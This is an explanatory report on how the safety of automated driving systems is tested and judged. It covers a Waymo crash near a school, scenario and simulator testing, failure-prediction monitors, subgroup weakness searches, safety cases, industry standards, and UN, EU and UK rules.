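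Approach speed matters just as much. When a car brakes equally hard over the same distance, the square of its speed falls by the same amount, whatever its initial speed. For the Waymo car, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that braked as hard from the same spot would have stopped in time from any speed below about 15.9 mph. For the modelled human, who started braking later, the amount was 17² − 14² = 93.

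| Approach speed | Contact speed with Waymo's braking | Contact speed with the modelled human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | No contact | 11.5 mph |
| 10 mph | No contact | 2.6 mph |

An attentive person who drove past the queue at 10 mph would have hit the girl more gently than the Waymo car did, if at all. This comparison is rough, because Waymo rounded the speeds and a slower car would have reached her a moment later. It also slightly understates the slower driver's advantage, because that driver would have covered less ground before braking.

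In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects to models like NIEON on these grounds, arguing that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the visible risks before a child appears. NHTSA's description of the scene, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), includes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Koopman considers a child running out between vehicles in such a place an ordinary event at school dropoff.

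On the other hand, 17 mph was already 8 mph below the limit. The car may have been driving slowly because of the school, or it may have still been accelerating after the turn. A scenario test could show which, though a video of the crash would not. The tester would test the car on the same street with and without the children, the crossing guard and the queue, and check whether it drives more slowly when they are there.

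NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school and the children nearby. That question covers the car's approach as well as its braking. The NTSB is also investigating and has not yet determined the probable cause. Reuters mentioned the NHTSA investigation on 9 November but reported no outcome.

Some harm involves no sudden conflict. The Los Angeles Times reports that a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a cat in 2025 when it pulled away. The cat had been under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to coax the cat out. The car needed to detect the woman and wait, and faster braking would not have helped.

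In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), which the company says can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. ReD is based on research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). The simulated driver in that paper keeps predicting what other vehicles will do, accumulates surprise when its predictions are wrong, and makes a new plan once the surprise passes a threshold. It can both brake and steer.

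Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict: a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and a car that fails to give way at an intersection. They set the model's parameters using the first two and kept the third as a test. None of the three involves a pedestrian. In the tests with a braking car ahead, the model tried to keep its starting speed. These tests are good evidence about reactions to other vehicles, but they do not establish that ReD would choose a sensible speed past a school.

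A more realistic model of a human driver reproduces more human failures. In one version of the oncoming-car conflict, most people crashed in a driving simulator, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 52%. Whether an ADS "beats a competent human" in this conflict can therefore depend on a setting the researchers choose. An ADS could also match the model with the 82% crash rate and still crash most of the time.

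### What chosen tests can miss

Somebody has to think of a situation class before anyone can test it. A list of test situations drawn up before electric scooters became common would not have included their riders. The tests also have to cover everything that affects the car's response. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Even a million simulations of a stopped school bus would not have revealed that error if the simulated worker was always right.

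Tests can cover all the parameters of a situation without covering all the ways it can look. A tester could run all 1,000 combinations of speed, distance and walking pace with the same digital child in the same red coat. This would test braking thoroughly, but for a DNN that has to recognise the child in an image, it would be close to repeating one test 1,000 times. If the system passed every test, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.3%, yet the network might still miss a child in a grey coat at dusk most of the time. The researchers found OpenPilot's failures in low sun because they varied the weather as well as the traffic.

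Tests can also miss failures that occur between the tested values. Li and colleagues had hoped to run fewer tests by ranking cases by difficulty, since a system that can handle a harder case should also handle an easier one. That holds for what a car can physically do, but the autopilots sometimes handled a harder case and failed an easier one. A tester who tried InterFuser's merge only at 5 and 10 metres would have missed the distance in between at which it nearly always crashed.

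Developers can also tune a system to a known set of tests, deliberately or not. If they rerun the same 1,000 cases after each change and keep the version that does best, they gradually select for performance on those cases. Norden and colleagues warn that passing a small fixed set guarantees nothing about real driving, and they recommend tests that change as the system changes. A regression test needs fixed cases, though, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a new release is better or the new cases are easier. A developer can keep the fixed set to detect lost abilities and have somebody else draw fresh cases to estimate failure rates.

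Developers can end up tuning a driving system to the simulator that tests it. Bojarski and colleagues report that PilotNet's simulator scores at first matched its driving on the road, but new versions then learned to steer by distortions in the simulated images, some of them too subtle for people to see. The first clue to this shortcut came when networks trained only to stay in their lane changed lanes perfectly along with the human driver, in recordings that somebody had left in the test set by mistake.

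A simulator that accurately predicted how past versions drove can therefore be wrong about the next version if developers chose that version for its simulator score, so checking the simulator against road driving once is not enough.

### Simulators that learn from recorded driving

PilotNet's simulator could replay only what a human driver had recorded. It couldn't turn day into night or let the car take an exit the driver had passed, and it put the car back in the middle of the road if the car strayed too far. Learned simulators can remove many of these limits. They use a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to generate what the sensors would register next, depending on what the car does.

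Wayve, a British developer of automated driving, described such a model in *GAIA-2* (2025). It generates video for several camera views at once, and the user can set the weather, the time of day, the road layout and the positions of other road users. In February 2026, Waymo announced its own world model, which is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates laser-scanner data as well as camera images. Waymo's examples of rare events included a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

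The main gain for tests of chosen situations is variety of appearance. A tester could run the pedestrian case with a thousand different children, coats, parked cars and skies, without an artist building each one. A recording of a school bus on a sunny morning could become a test at dusk in the rain. The tester still has to specify the school bus, but exploring each class of situation takes much less work.

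However, a world model is also a DNN, and it has the fewest training examples of the rarest situations. It may generate a police officer who looks convincing but makes gestures that no officer would make, or a flood with realistic reflections but no consistent depth. If a company trains its driving network and world model on the same recordings, both may be weak on the same situations. The car could then pass a test because the simulator left out the detail that causes trouble on real roads.

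One common measure of realism for generated video, the Fréchet video distance, compares the overall statistics of generated clips with those of real ones. Like average precision, it hides local errors. If one clip in 10,000 shows a school bus whose stop arm fades in and out, the distance barely changes.

Another check is whether simulated road users behave realistically. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that began in 2023, each entry generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a real traffic scene. An entry scores higher the more probable its simulations make the real outcome, as measured by speeds, distances, collisions and similar features. This rewards a simulator for producing a realistic range of behaviour instead of one average future. But the score is also an average over many scenes, most of them ordinary, and it does not test whether a DNN responds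 to simulated images as it would to real ones.

A more direct check is to give the driving system a real recording and a generated copy of the same scene. If it detects a real child at 30 metres but the generated one only at 22 metres, the simulator makes the task too hard. If it detects the generated child from farther away than the real one, the simulator makes the task too easy, which is more dangerous. This checks perception but not the whole drive, because the recorded scene doesn't change in response to what the car does.

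To check the whole drive, testers can run the same concrete cases in the simulator and on a track, but they need to compare the results case by case. Suppose a car fails 10 cases out of 100 in the simulator and 10 out of 100 on the track. The totals agree, but if only one case appears on both lists, the simulator predicted which cases the car would fail no better than chance, since 10 cases picked at random would also include one of the track failures on average. The simulator could still be useful for estimating the total number of failures, but not for deciding whether the car can handle a particular situation.

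Track tests can cover a stopped school bus or a pedestrian dummy, but not a tornado, and if nobody has recorded a situation, a simulation of it can't be compared with real recordings. A developer can partly make up for this by withholding some of the recordings it does have. It could train the world model without any recordings of flooded roads, have the model generate floods, and then check whether the car responds to them as it does to the real floods in the withheld recordings. If the responses match for floods and for several other withheld classes, the developer has some reason to trust the simulator with a class that has no recordings.

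## Can behaviour be predicted in situations that were never tested?

Even with a perfect simulator, a tester can run only the situations that somebody has thought of, and a car will meet others. Testers can only predict how it will behave in those. In 2020, Utesch and colleagues proposed basing the predictions on a model of what the system can do, such as how much of a sign must be visible for the system to recognise it, or whether the car slows down when a parked van blocks its view. If the model is right, a tester can predict the car's behaviour in a new situation from the abilities that the situation requires.

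Psychologists have long predicted how people will behave in situations that were never tested. Utesch and colleagues give the example of memory. Experiments with nonsense syllables and rows of numbers established that people forget most new material almost at once, that they can immediately repeat about five to seven items, and that grouping the items helps. Psychologists can therefore predict, without testing those particular passwords or examining anyone's brain, that most people will struggle to remember a password of 12 random characters but will remember one made of five ordinary words, although it is almost three times as long.

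### Four ways to learn what a system can do

Utesch and colleagues suggest studying driving systems with controlled experiments of the same kind. The experimenter changes one feature of a scene, keeps everything else the same, records how the car reacts and uses the result to choose the next experiment. This can show when an ability fails and what it depends on. However, the method is slow and reveals nothing about features the experimenter never thinks to change.

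In penetration testing, a method borrowed from computer security, testers look for the easiest way to make the system fail. They might put tape on a traffic sign, splash mud on a camera, shine a torch into it, disconnect a component or send the car false radio messages. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but doesn't show how often it would matter in traffic. An unsuccessful attack may only mean that the attacker lacked skill.

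In shadow mode, a person drives while the system only records what it would have done. If the driver goes too fast, follows too closely and nearly hits the car ahead, the log may show that the system would have driven more slowly and kept its distance. Developers can collect such comparisons from many cars in ordinary traffic without endangering anyone. But nobody can know what would have happened if the system had been driving. The human driver also determines which situations come up, so the car stays in its lane even if the system would have drifted out of it a minute earlier.

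Supervised driving removes that problem by letting the system drive while a person stands ready to take over. It tests the whole car, with real consequences for its mistakes, until the person intervenes. However, rare situations still seldom come up, and a faultless drive doesn't show why the car did the right thing.

Developers would alternate between experiments and attacks until they believed the system was ready for traffic, then use shadow mode as a kind of theory exam and supervised driving as a practical exam. Utesch and colleagues don't say how many experiments are enough.

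### One experiment in full

Suppose a tester wants to know how much of a stop sign must be visible for a car to stop. They put up a sign at a junction on a test track, delete the junction from the car's map and leave out the white line on the road, since the car could use the map or the line to stop without detecting the sign. The car always approaches at 30 mph, on a dry road, in overcast daylight. The tester covers part of the sign with a board, starting from the left edge. They make 50 runs at each level of coverage, because sensor noise can change the result between runs, and record whether the car brakes to a stop before the junction. The results here are invented.

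| Share of the sign covered | Stops in 50 runs | Chance of stopping according to the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 99.8% |
| 20% | 49 | 98% |
| 40% | 44 | 88% |
| 60% | 25 | 50% |
| 80% | 6 | 12% |

The curve is a logistic function, which falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0. If x is the percentage covered, then

chance of stopping = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((x − 60) ÷ 10))

The tester has never tried 50%. The curve gives a 73% chance of stopping there, or about 37 stops in 50 runs. Allowing for luck and for uncertainty in the curve, anything from 29 to 44 stops would fit the prediction. The tester writes this range down before making the runs.

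If the car stops 35 times, the model has passed its first test. If it stops only 12 times, fewer than when the board covered more of the sign, something other than the visible area must also affect whether it stops. The autopilot InterFuser was inconsistent in this way when merging.

The tester should also cover the sign completely. With the sign covered, the curve predicts about one stop in 50 runs. If the car stops in 40 of them, it has been responding to something else, perhaps the signpost or the shape of the junction.

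So far, the tester has only predicted behaviour between tested values. It would be more ambitious to predict what the car does when the board covers the sign from the right, when snow covers it, or when a lorry hides half of a school bus's stop arm. Each of these predictions relies more heavily on the assumption that the car has a general ability to recognise partly covered stop signs. The school bus is the most useful case, because a wrong prediction there would show that the ability is narrower than the tester assumed.

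Waymo's software of autumn 2025 drove past stopped school buses because of a decision about priority vehicles, so a model of what the cars could recognise would have wrongly predicted that they would stop. A tester who records only braking can't distinguish a car that fails to detect the stop arm from one that detects it and drives on, so the tester also has to record the perception software's output.

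### Which features matter?

A simulator makes such experiments much faster. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* describes an experiment in the CARLA simulator in which researchers moved a pedestrian around an otherwise unchanged scene and measured how well a network marked the pedestrian's outline at each position. The network did better when the pedestrian was closer, as expected. But the results were not symmetrical from left to right, so distance couldn't be the only factor.

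The Lamarr Institute warns that a weakness at one position may come from a mixture of position, contrast and occlusion. To find out, testers have to vary several features together, and the number of combinations soon gets out of hand. Covering arrays are a compromise. They are small sets of tests in which every combination of, say, two features appears at least once. With three features that have two values each, there are eight possible pedestrians, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

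| Test | Light | Coat | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dark | Standing |
| 2 | Day | Bright | Crouching |
| 3 | Night | Dark | Crouching |
| 4 | Night | Bright | Standing |

The saving grows quickly with more features. The table also shows the method's weakness, because a network that misses only people standing in a dark coat at night will pass all four tests.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. However, a DNN may depend on combinations that no engineer would think to list. In the paper's example, an object detector is tested with different combinations of vehicle type, vehicle colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, while everything stays in the same place. The paper recommends adding random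 tests, since a failure that requires more features than the planned tests combine can go undetected.

Combinatorial testing is no longer unusual. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that ISO/PAS 21448, an industry specification for the safety of driving functions, suggests it. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a variant in which experts keep the number of tests manageable by choosing the combinations that matter.

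A tester can also use metamorphic testing, which means changing an image in a way that should leave the right answer unchanged. A road that bends left in sunshine still bends left in fog, so a network that steers left in one image and right in the other must be wrong at least once. The tester doesn't need to know the correct steering angle. *DeepTest* (Tian and Ray, 2017) added rain, fog, blur and changes of light to driving images and found thousands of errors in three of the best networks from a public self-driving competition. Those networks are long out of date, but the method still works on any network that accepts images. The method can't catch a network that is consistently wrong, such as one that ignores school buses in both sunshine and fog.

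### Letting software find the weak groups

All these methods require somebody to suspect a particular feature. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) automated much of the search in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. Their program uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, to label every person in a test set by attributes such as age, clothing colour and blurriness. A second program then searches the attributes, alone and in pairs, for large groups with unusually many errors.

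They first tried it on about 200,000 celebrity portraits that people had already labelled. A general image classifier recognised the subject as a person in 94.4% of them, but it failed on 69% of the 2,947 pictures of women in hats, apparently because it often classified the hat instead of the woman.

CLIP makes mistakes too, and they can hide a weakness. If it wrongly labels bare-headed women as wearing hats, the classifier's error rate on women in hats looks lower than it is. With CLIP's labels, the classifier seemed to fail on only 38% of women in hats. Gannamaneni and colleagues had people check a small sample of the labels, estimated how often CLIP was wrong and corrected for it, which raised the figure to 61%. The correction can also overshoot, as it did for people in hats without beards, where it gave 69% when the true figure was 51%.

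The tests on road images used one network that detects pedestrians and another that marks their outlines. They excluded pedestrians who took up very few pixels, partly because neither CLIP nor a person can determine much about someone who appears so small.

| Network's test data | Errors among all pedestrians | Errors in the worst of the five listed groups | Share of pedestrians in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
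| BDD100k, with many night scenes | 5.7% | 22% | 14% |
| Cityscapes, with many grey scenes | 1.5% | 10% | 9% |

Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak groups. These groups are big enough to matter, and an engineer can act on their descriptions. But the descriptions need checking, because CLIP's label for dark skin was right only about 55% of the time in the Cityscapes sample. Dark coats and dark streets can also occur together, so the attribute in a group's description may not be the cause of the errors.

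A group can also look weak by luck. Nine attributes with two values each produce 162 groups, counting single attributes and pairs. If a developer flagged every group whose errors had less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, they would flag about eight even if the network had no weak groups. To guard against this, the developer can treat each flagged group as a prediction and test it on new pictures.

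Subgroup discovery could help with untested situations in the same way. Suppose a detector often misses people in dark clothes behind parked cars. A tester can predict that it will miss a road worker in a dark jacket behind a barrier, then stage the scene to check. But the search can't find a weakness involving barriers if nobody included barriers in the list of attributes or the test pictures.

### Can a monitor see a failure coming?

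Some researchers train a second model to predict when a driving model will fail. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, started from the idea that failures are more likely in heavy traffic, at complicated junctions or in bad weather. They recorded where a driving model's choices differed from a human driver's, trained a second model on these differences and found that it could learn to predict them.

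Other methods look for unfamiliar input. One way is to train a network to compress and reconstruct ordinary driving images. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so a bad reconstruction can serve as a warning. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that such a monitor predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road in a simulator, up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms 1% of the time in normal conditions. The researchers had added unexpected conditions to the simulation, which probably made unfamiliar images a better sign of trouble than they would be in everyday driving.

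Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They attached a small monitor to three driving models in CARLA. The monitor reads the numbers each model uses to represent nearby road users, its own plan and the road layout, and estimates whether the car will crash, leave its route or run a red light or stop sign within two seconds. They trained the monitor on 132 routes and tested it on others. The table gives the share of failures it warned of.

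| Driving model | Test routes from the original set | 220 new routes | 20 routes from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 72% | 68% |
| UniAD | 73% | 72% | 50% |
| VAD | 71% | 69% | 65% |

For the original set, the researchers chose an alarm threshold that limited false alarms to at most 5% of uneventful frames. For the new routes, they reused thresholds chosen earlier, and false alarms stayed between about 3% and 6%. Some of what the monitor had learned about these models' failures therefore carried over to new roads, though not necessarily to new kinds of failure.

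The average warning on the original routes was between 0.7 and 1.2 seconds, with missed failures counted as zero. A car that starts to brake hard one second before a collision can slow from 30 to about 14 mph, which would make many crashes much less severe.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on real roads, where failures are much rarer than in the benchmark. If a car makes one serious mistake in 100 hours of driving, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise the alarm for about five of those hours and would have a 70% chance of catching the mistake. A robotaxi that braked at every alarm would be unusable and would probably cause rear-end crashes.

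Combining two weak signals of failure can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a robot monitor that raises an alarm only when the input is unfamiliar and the robot's choice of action is very uncertain. The monitor predicted 91% of failures and raised fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of the two signals. Unfamiliar input alone is a weak signal because robots often succeed in unfamiliar scenes, as cars often do on unfamiliar streets.

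### What does looking inside add?

The success of Liang and colleagues' monitor, which reads a model's internal numbers, suggests that looking inside the model is worthwhile. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether looking inside is necessary. They also used VAD, but with recorded drives instead of a simulator. They trained separate monitors on VAD's internal planning numbers and on information available without looking inside: the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path.

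Each monitor's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen non-failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Type of failure | Inside only | Outside only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Final direction off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
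| Contact with the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Less than 1 m from a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not given |

The internal numbers do predict failures, but adding them to the outside information brought no clear improvement. A result from Liang and colleagues fits this. When they removed the numbers about the car's own plan from their DriveTransformer monitor, the share of failures it caught on the new routes fell from 68% to 41%, while removing those about the road made almost no difference. Much of what the monitor learned may therefore have been available from the planned path. The methods they compared it with also used planned paths but, as far as the paper describes them, applied fixed formulas, whereas the monitor learned from recorded failures. This training may account for part of the monitor's lead over those methods.

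In this audit, two measures of how unusual a scene was were poor predictors of VAD's failures. One scored 0.500, no better than guessing, and the other scored 0.526, hardly better. Both worked moderately well for another network, which maps lanes. A detector for unfamiliar input can help when strange input causes the failure, but a stopped school bus on a sunny morning is an ordinary scene, and VAD often failed in scenes that looked ordinary.

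The score of 0.922 for direction is also misleading. Errors of direction are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can score well by recognising turns. Using the navigation command alone as a predictor gave a score of 0.795. Within sharp turns, where warnings would be most useful, Advani and colleagues found that all their monitors performed close to chance. The monitors could identify a risky type of situation, but could barely predict when the planner would fail in it. Like a crash rate, a failure predictor's overall score can hide poor performance in particular situations, so its results also need to be broken down by situation class.

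Researchers also look inside a network to find out which concepts it uses. A concept probe is a simple classifier used to test whether a concept, such as "school bus with its stop arm out", can be read from the network's internal numbers. If it can, the network has the information but may still not use it to plan a path. Researchers can check this by altering the numbers that represent the stop arm and seeing whether the plan changes. Liang and colleagues say that their own readings show associations with failures and that establishing causes would require interventions of this kind.

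Utesch and colleagues note that explanations of single decisions don't predict how a network will handle a whole type of situation. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that such explanations may not be reliable even for one decision.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor for driving models that output their reasoning as text. The monitor checks whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre described in the text. It could catch a model that writes "stop for the school bus" and then plans a path around it, but not one that fails to detect the bus, writes that it will drive on, and plans a path to match.

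### Do neural networks have abilities in the human sense?

The approach depends on a DNN having fairly stable abilities that human words describe. Ten well-chosen experiments can reveal a lot about how a network will handle an eleventh case if "recognises partly hidden pedestrians" is a real ability of that network, but they reveal little if the phrase is only a label for thousands of unrelated reactions.

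Some evidence supports the assumption. Programs that search by clothing and occlusion have found groups of pedestrians on which a network performs poorly, and human labels confirmed that women in hats were one such group. Detection improves as a pedestrian gets closer. The network of Zheng and colleagues could steer around obstacles on a highway without being trained to do so. Some monitors also worked on new routes, which suggests that a model's failures have something in common.

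There is also plenty of evidence that behaviour in untested situations is hard to predict. InterFuser succeeded at two distances but failed at the distance between them. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same ordinary accuracy but different weaknesses, so an ability measured in one copy may be missing in another. If trouser colour can affect a detector, the list of features that might matter is practically endless.

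Abrecht and colleagues give a more basic reason to doubt such predictions. People describe driving conditions by weather, roads and traffic, while a network receives pixels or laser points. Two scenes with the same description can differ in countless details, and nobody can list all the ones that matter to the network. They therefore recommend recording real driving under many conditions, so that the data include details nobody specified.

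Correct behaviour can also mislead a tester. In one of their examples, a network has never seen a certain sign that requires stopping. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the car stops, and the tester wrongly concludes that the network recognises the sign. A failure can also have different causes. A car may miss a stop sign because of a sticker designed to fool the network or because the training data contained no such sign, and the two causes lead to different predictions about how the car will handle the next sign.

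Testers also can't assume that a stronger system can do everything a weaker one can. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) ran three driving systems, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through the same simulated scenario. Their results suggest that even an advanced system has weaknesses that a less advanced one can compensate for by taking control at the right moment. This is weak evidence because it comes from one scenario in which the systems' outputs didn't steer the car, but it agrees with the uneven results of the four autopilots that Li and colleagues tested.

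Fu and colleagues also classified more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported in California for 2021. Software or hardware that worked as built but wasn't good enough for the situation caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. Even an imperfect model of a system's abilities would therefore address the more common cause of disengagements.

Human categories seem to work as a rough guide. Distance, darkness and occlusion have fairly regular effects on many networks, so predictions based on them should often be right. Finer predictions, such as whether a car will pull out into a particular gap, are much less reliable. All of these predictions apply only to a single software version, so testers would have to repeat at least the key experiments for every release.

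### What would count as a successful prediction?

To show convincingly that behaviour can be predicted in untested situations, researchers would have to publish their predictions before the tests, because a failure is easy to explain after it has happened. The developer would freeze the software, and the researchers would build a model of its abilities from experiments. An independent body would then choose classes of situation that those experiments had left out, and the researchers would publish a predicted failure rate, with a range, for each class.

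The predictions should also beat a simple guess. If a car passes 95% of all tests, somebody who predicts a 5% failure rate for every new class will often be nearly right. The classes therefore need to include some in which the model predicts frequent failure. In this invented example, each class gets 100 test runs:

| Untested situation class | Simple guess | Prediction from abilities | Actual failure rate |
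|---|---|---|---|
| A road worker's stop paddle, half hidden by a van | 5% | 40% | 44% |
| A stop sign that a storm has tilted | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| A school bus's stop arm in low sun | 5% | 30% | 27% |
| A police officer's hand signals at night | 5% | 10% | 61% |

The ability model's predictions are off by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for the simple guess, so the model is clearly useful. Its first three predictions are excellent, but its prediction for hand signals is badly wrong, probably because the experiments were all about signs. The average error would hide this failure, so the demonstration has to succeed for each class of situation separately.

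Published studies have only partly tested whether such predictions are possible. Liang and colleagues fixed their alarm thresholds before they tried the monitor on new routes, but the monitor predicts failures two seconds ahead, which is too late to decide whether a car should be on the road. Zheng and colleagues tested their network on situations withheld from its training, but did not first predict how well it would do. Both studies could be turned into a proper test without new technology. The researchers would mainly have to write down their predictions before testing, and a company would have to let outsiders test a fixed version of its software.

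A useful model would also show how uncertain each prediction is. For hand signals, it might have predicted a failure rate between 0 and 70%. A range that wide would not justify letting the car drive past a police officer, but testers could use it to decide what to stage next.

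## What evidence should be required before a system may drive?

Someone has to decide whether a car may drive before anyone knows how it handles every situation. Crash rates, staged tests and experiments on a system's abilities can each support part of that decision. Developers usually combine this evidence in a safety case, and authorities are starting to require one.

### What goes into a safety case

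A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. The top claim might be that a robotaxi service in Austin poses no unreasonable risk. One claim supporting it would be that the cars stop for school buses whenever the law requires it, which rests on several narrower claims. The car has to detect the stop arm and stay put until the arm folds back. Remote staff have to give correct answers to the car's queries. The company has to find out about violations quickly.

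A low crash rate does not show that the system responds correctly to a school bus's stop arm, so the developer has to find other evidence for that claim or leave it visibly unsupported.

| Evidence | What it can support | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Crash record | Total harm on similar roads | Rare situations and new releases |
| Staged and simulated encounters | The failure rate in the variants tested | Variants that nobody listed |
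| Experiments on abilities | Predictions for similar untested cases | Abilities narrower than the tester assumed |
| Review of the design and working methods | Engineers fix known faults and rerun old tests | Learned weights, which no reviewer can interpret |
| Records from service | Whether the earlier claims were true | Available only after launch |

*Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes that an assessor check the support for each claim by asking whether the company has specified a suitable process, and then whether it applied that process. A company might have an excellent written procedure for testing how every release handles school buses, but have skipped it for the release now on the road.

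A good overall record can make a safety case worse. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, largely because everyone assumed that a type with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, fears a similar "documentation exercise" for automated cars if manufacturers alone judge their own safety cases.

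### The industry standards

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a corrupted memory cell. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where everything works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. Fu and colleagues explain that a triggering condition, such as glare or an unusual road user, exposes such an insufficiency. The developer has to identify these conditions and set criteria for an acceptable response.

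ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Waymo's history provides examples:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops for a bus in a test and the engineers have the result | The car slows for deep water but drives on, and the company has filed a recall |
| **Unknown** | The car would handle the situation, but nobody has checked | In early September 2025, a car with the new software waits for a school bus and calculates that it is blocking the bus |

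Developers reduce the number of known hazardous situations by fixing the system or keeping it out of them. They reduce the number of unknown ones by searching for problems, and then have to argue that those remaining are rare enough. A developer can easily base that argument on total miles driven without a surprise, which again relies on an aggregate metric. An update can also make a previously safe situation hazardous without anybody noticing.

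UL 4600, a 2020 American standard whose development Koopman led, covers the safety case itself. It requires developers to address each topic on its long lists or explain why the topic doesn't apply, but it doesn't set a minimum level of performance. Its most useful idea here is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. For example, if a developer claims that its cars pass at most one in 10,000 stopped school buses, and they actually pass five in 10,000, that is evidence against the claim even if nobody is hurt. Crashes per million miles can also be an indicator, but only for a claim about crashes.

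ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same thinking to machine learning. It covers safety requirements for the learned parts, the data used to train and test them, and monitoring after release. For school buses, a developer would have to define what the training data need to contain, such as short buses, buses at dusk and buses half hidden by lorries, and then check the data for gaps.

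All four standards tell a developer how to organise the work. None says how often a car may drive past a school bus.

### What authorities ask for

| Authority | Overall standard | Evidence by situation class |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Yes, but the manufacturer sets most of the criteria |
| European Union | No more risk than comparable manual driving | Yes, with numbers for a few classes |
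| United Kingdom | Careful and competent driving | Not settled in the Act; legality counts separately |
| US federal government | No unreasonable risk, mostly judged after launch | Only when it investigates a defect |
| California | Permits in stages | Yes, for the return of Waymo to freeways |

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules come in two texts because they fall under two treaties. One text is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The first text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the countries concerned on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after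 six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the global regulation sets no single performance metric and instead requires manufacturers to submit a safety case. In March meeting records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that both the UN Regulation and the global technical regulation (GTR) rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and the system must also obey traffic laws. An auditor could therefore ask for the school bus evidence, but the rules do not specify what result is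 good enough.

Even "competent and careful" can be interpreted in different ways. A British proposal from May, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase, either with a model of a reference driver or by specifying good behaviour. Schumann and colleagues showed with simulated drivers that one setting in such a model can determine whether a system outperforms it.

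The European Union goes further. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains numerical criteria for several situation classes. If another vehicle cuts in, a car whose passengers all wear seat belts must avoid a collision whenever

time-to-collision ≥ v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 2

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared, 0.1 is the number of seconds before braking starts, and 0.3 is the number of seconds the braking then takes to reach full strength. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

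EU rules require a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind something. On Waymo's figures, the car that hit the girl in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h or slightly more, so it would have been close to the limit. The attentive human in Waymo's model slowed by about 5 km/h and would clearly have failed. The EU criterion and Waymo's comparison therefore give very different results for the same emergency. The EU rules also require cars to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but they set no numerical threshold for this.

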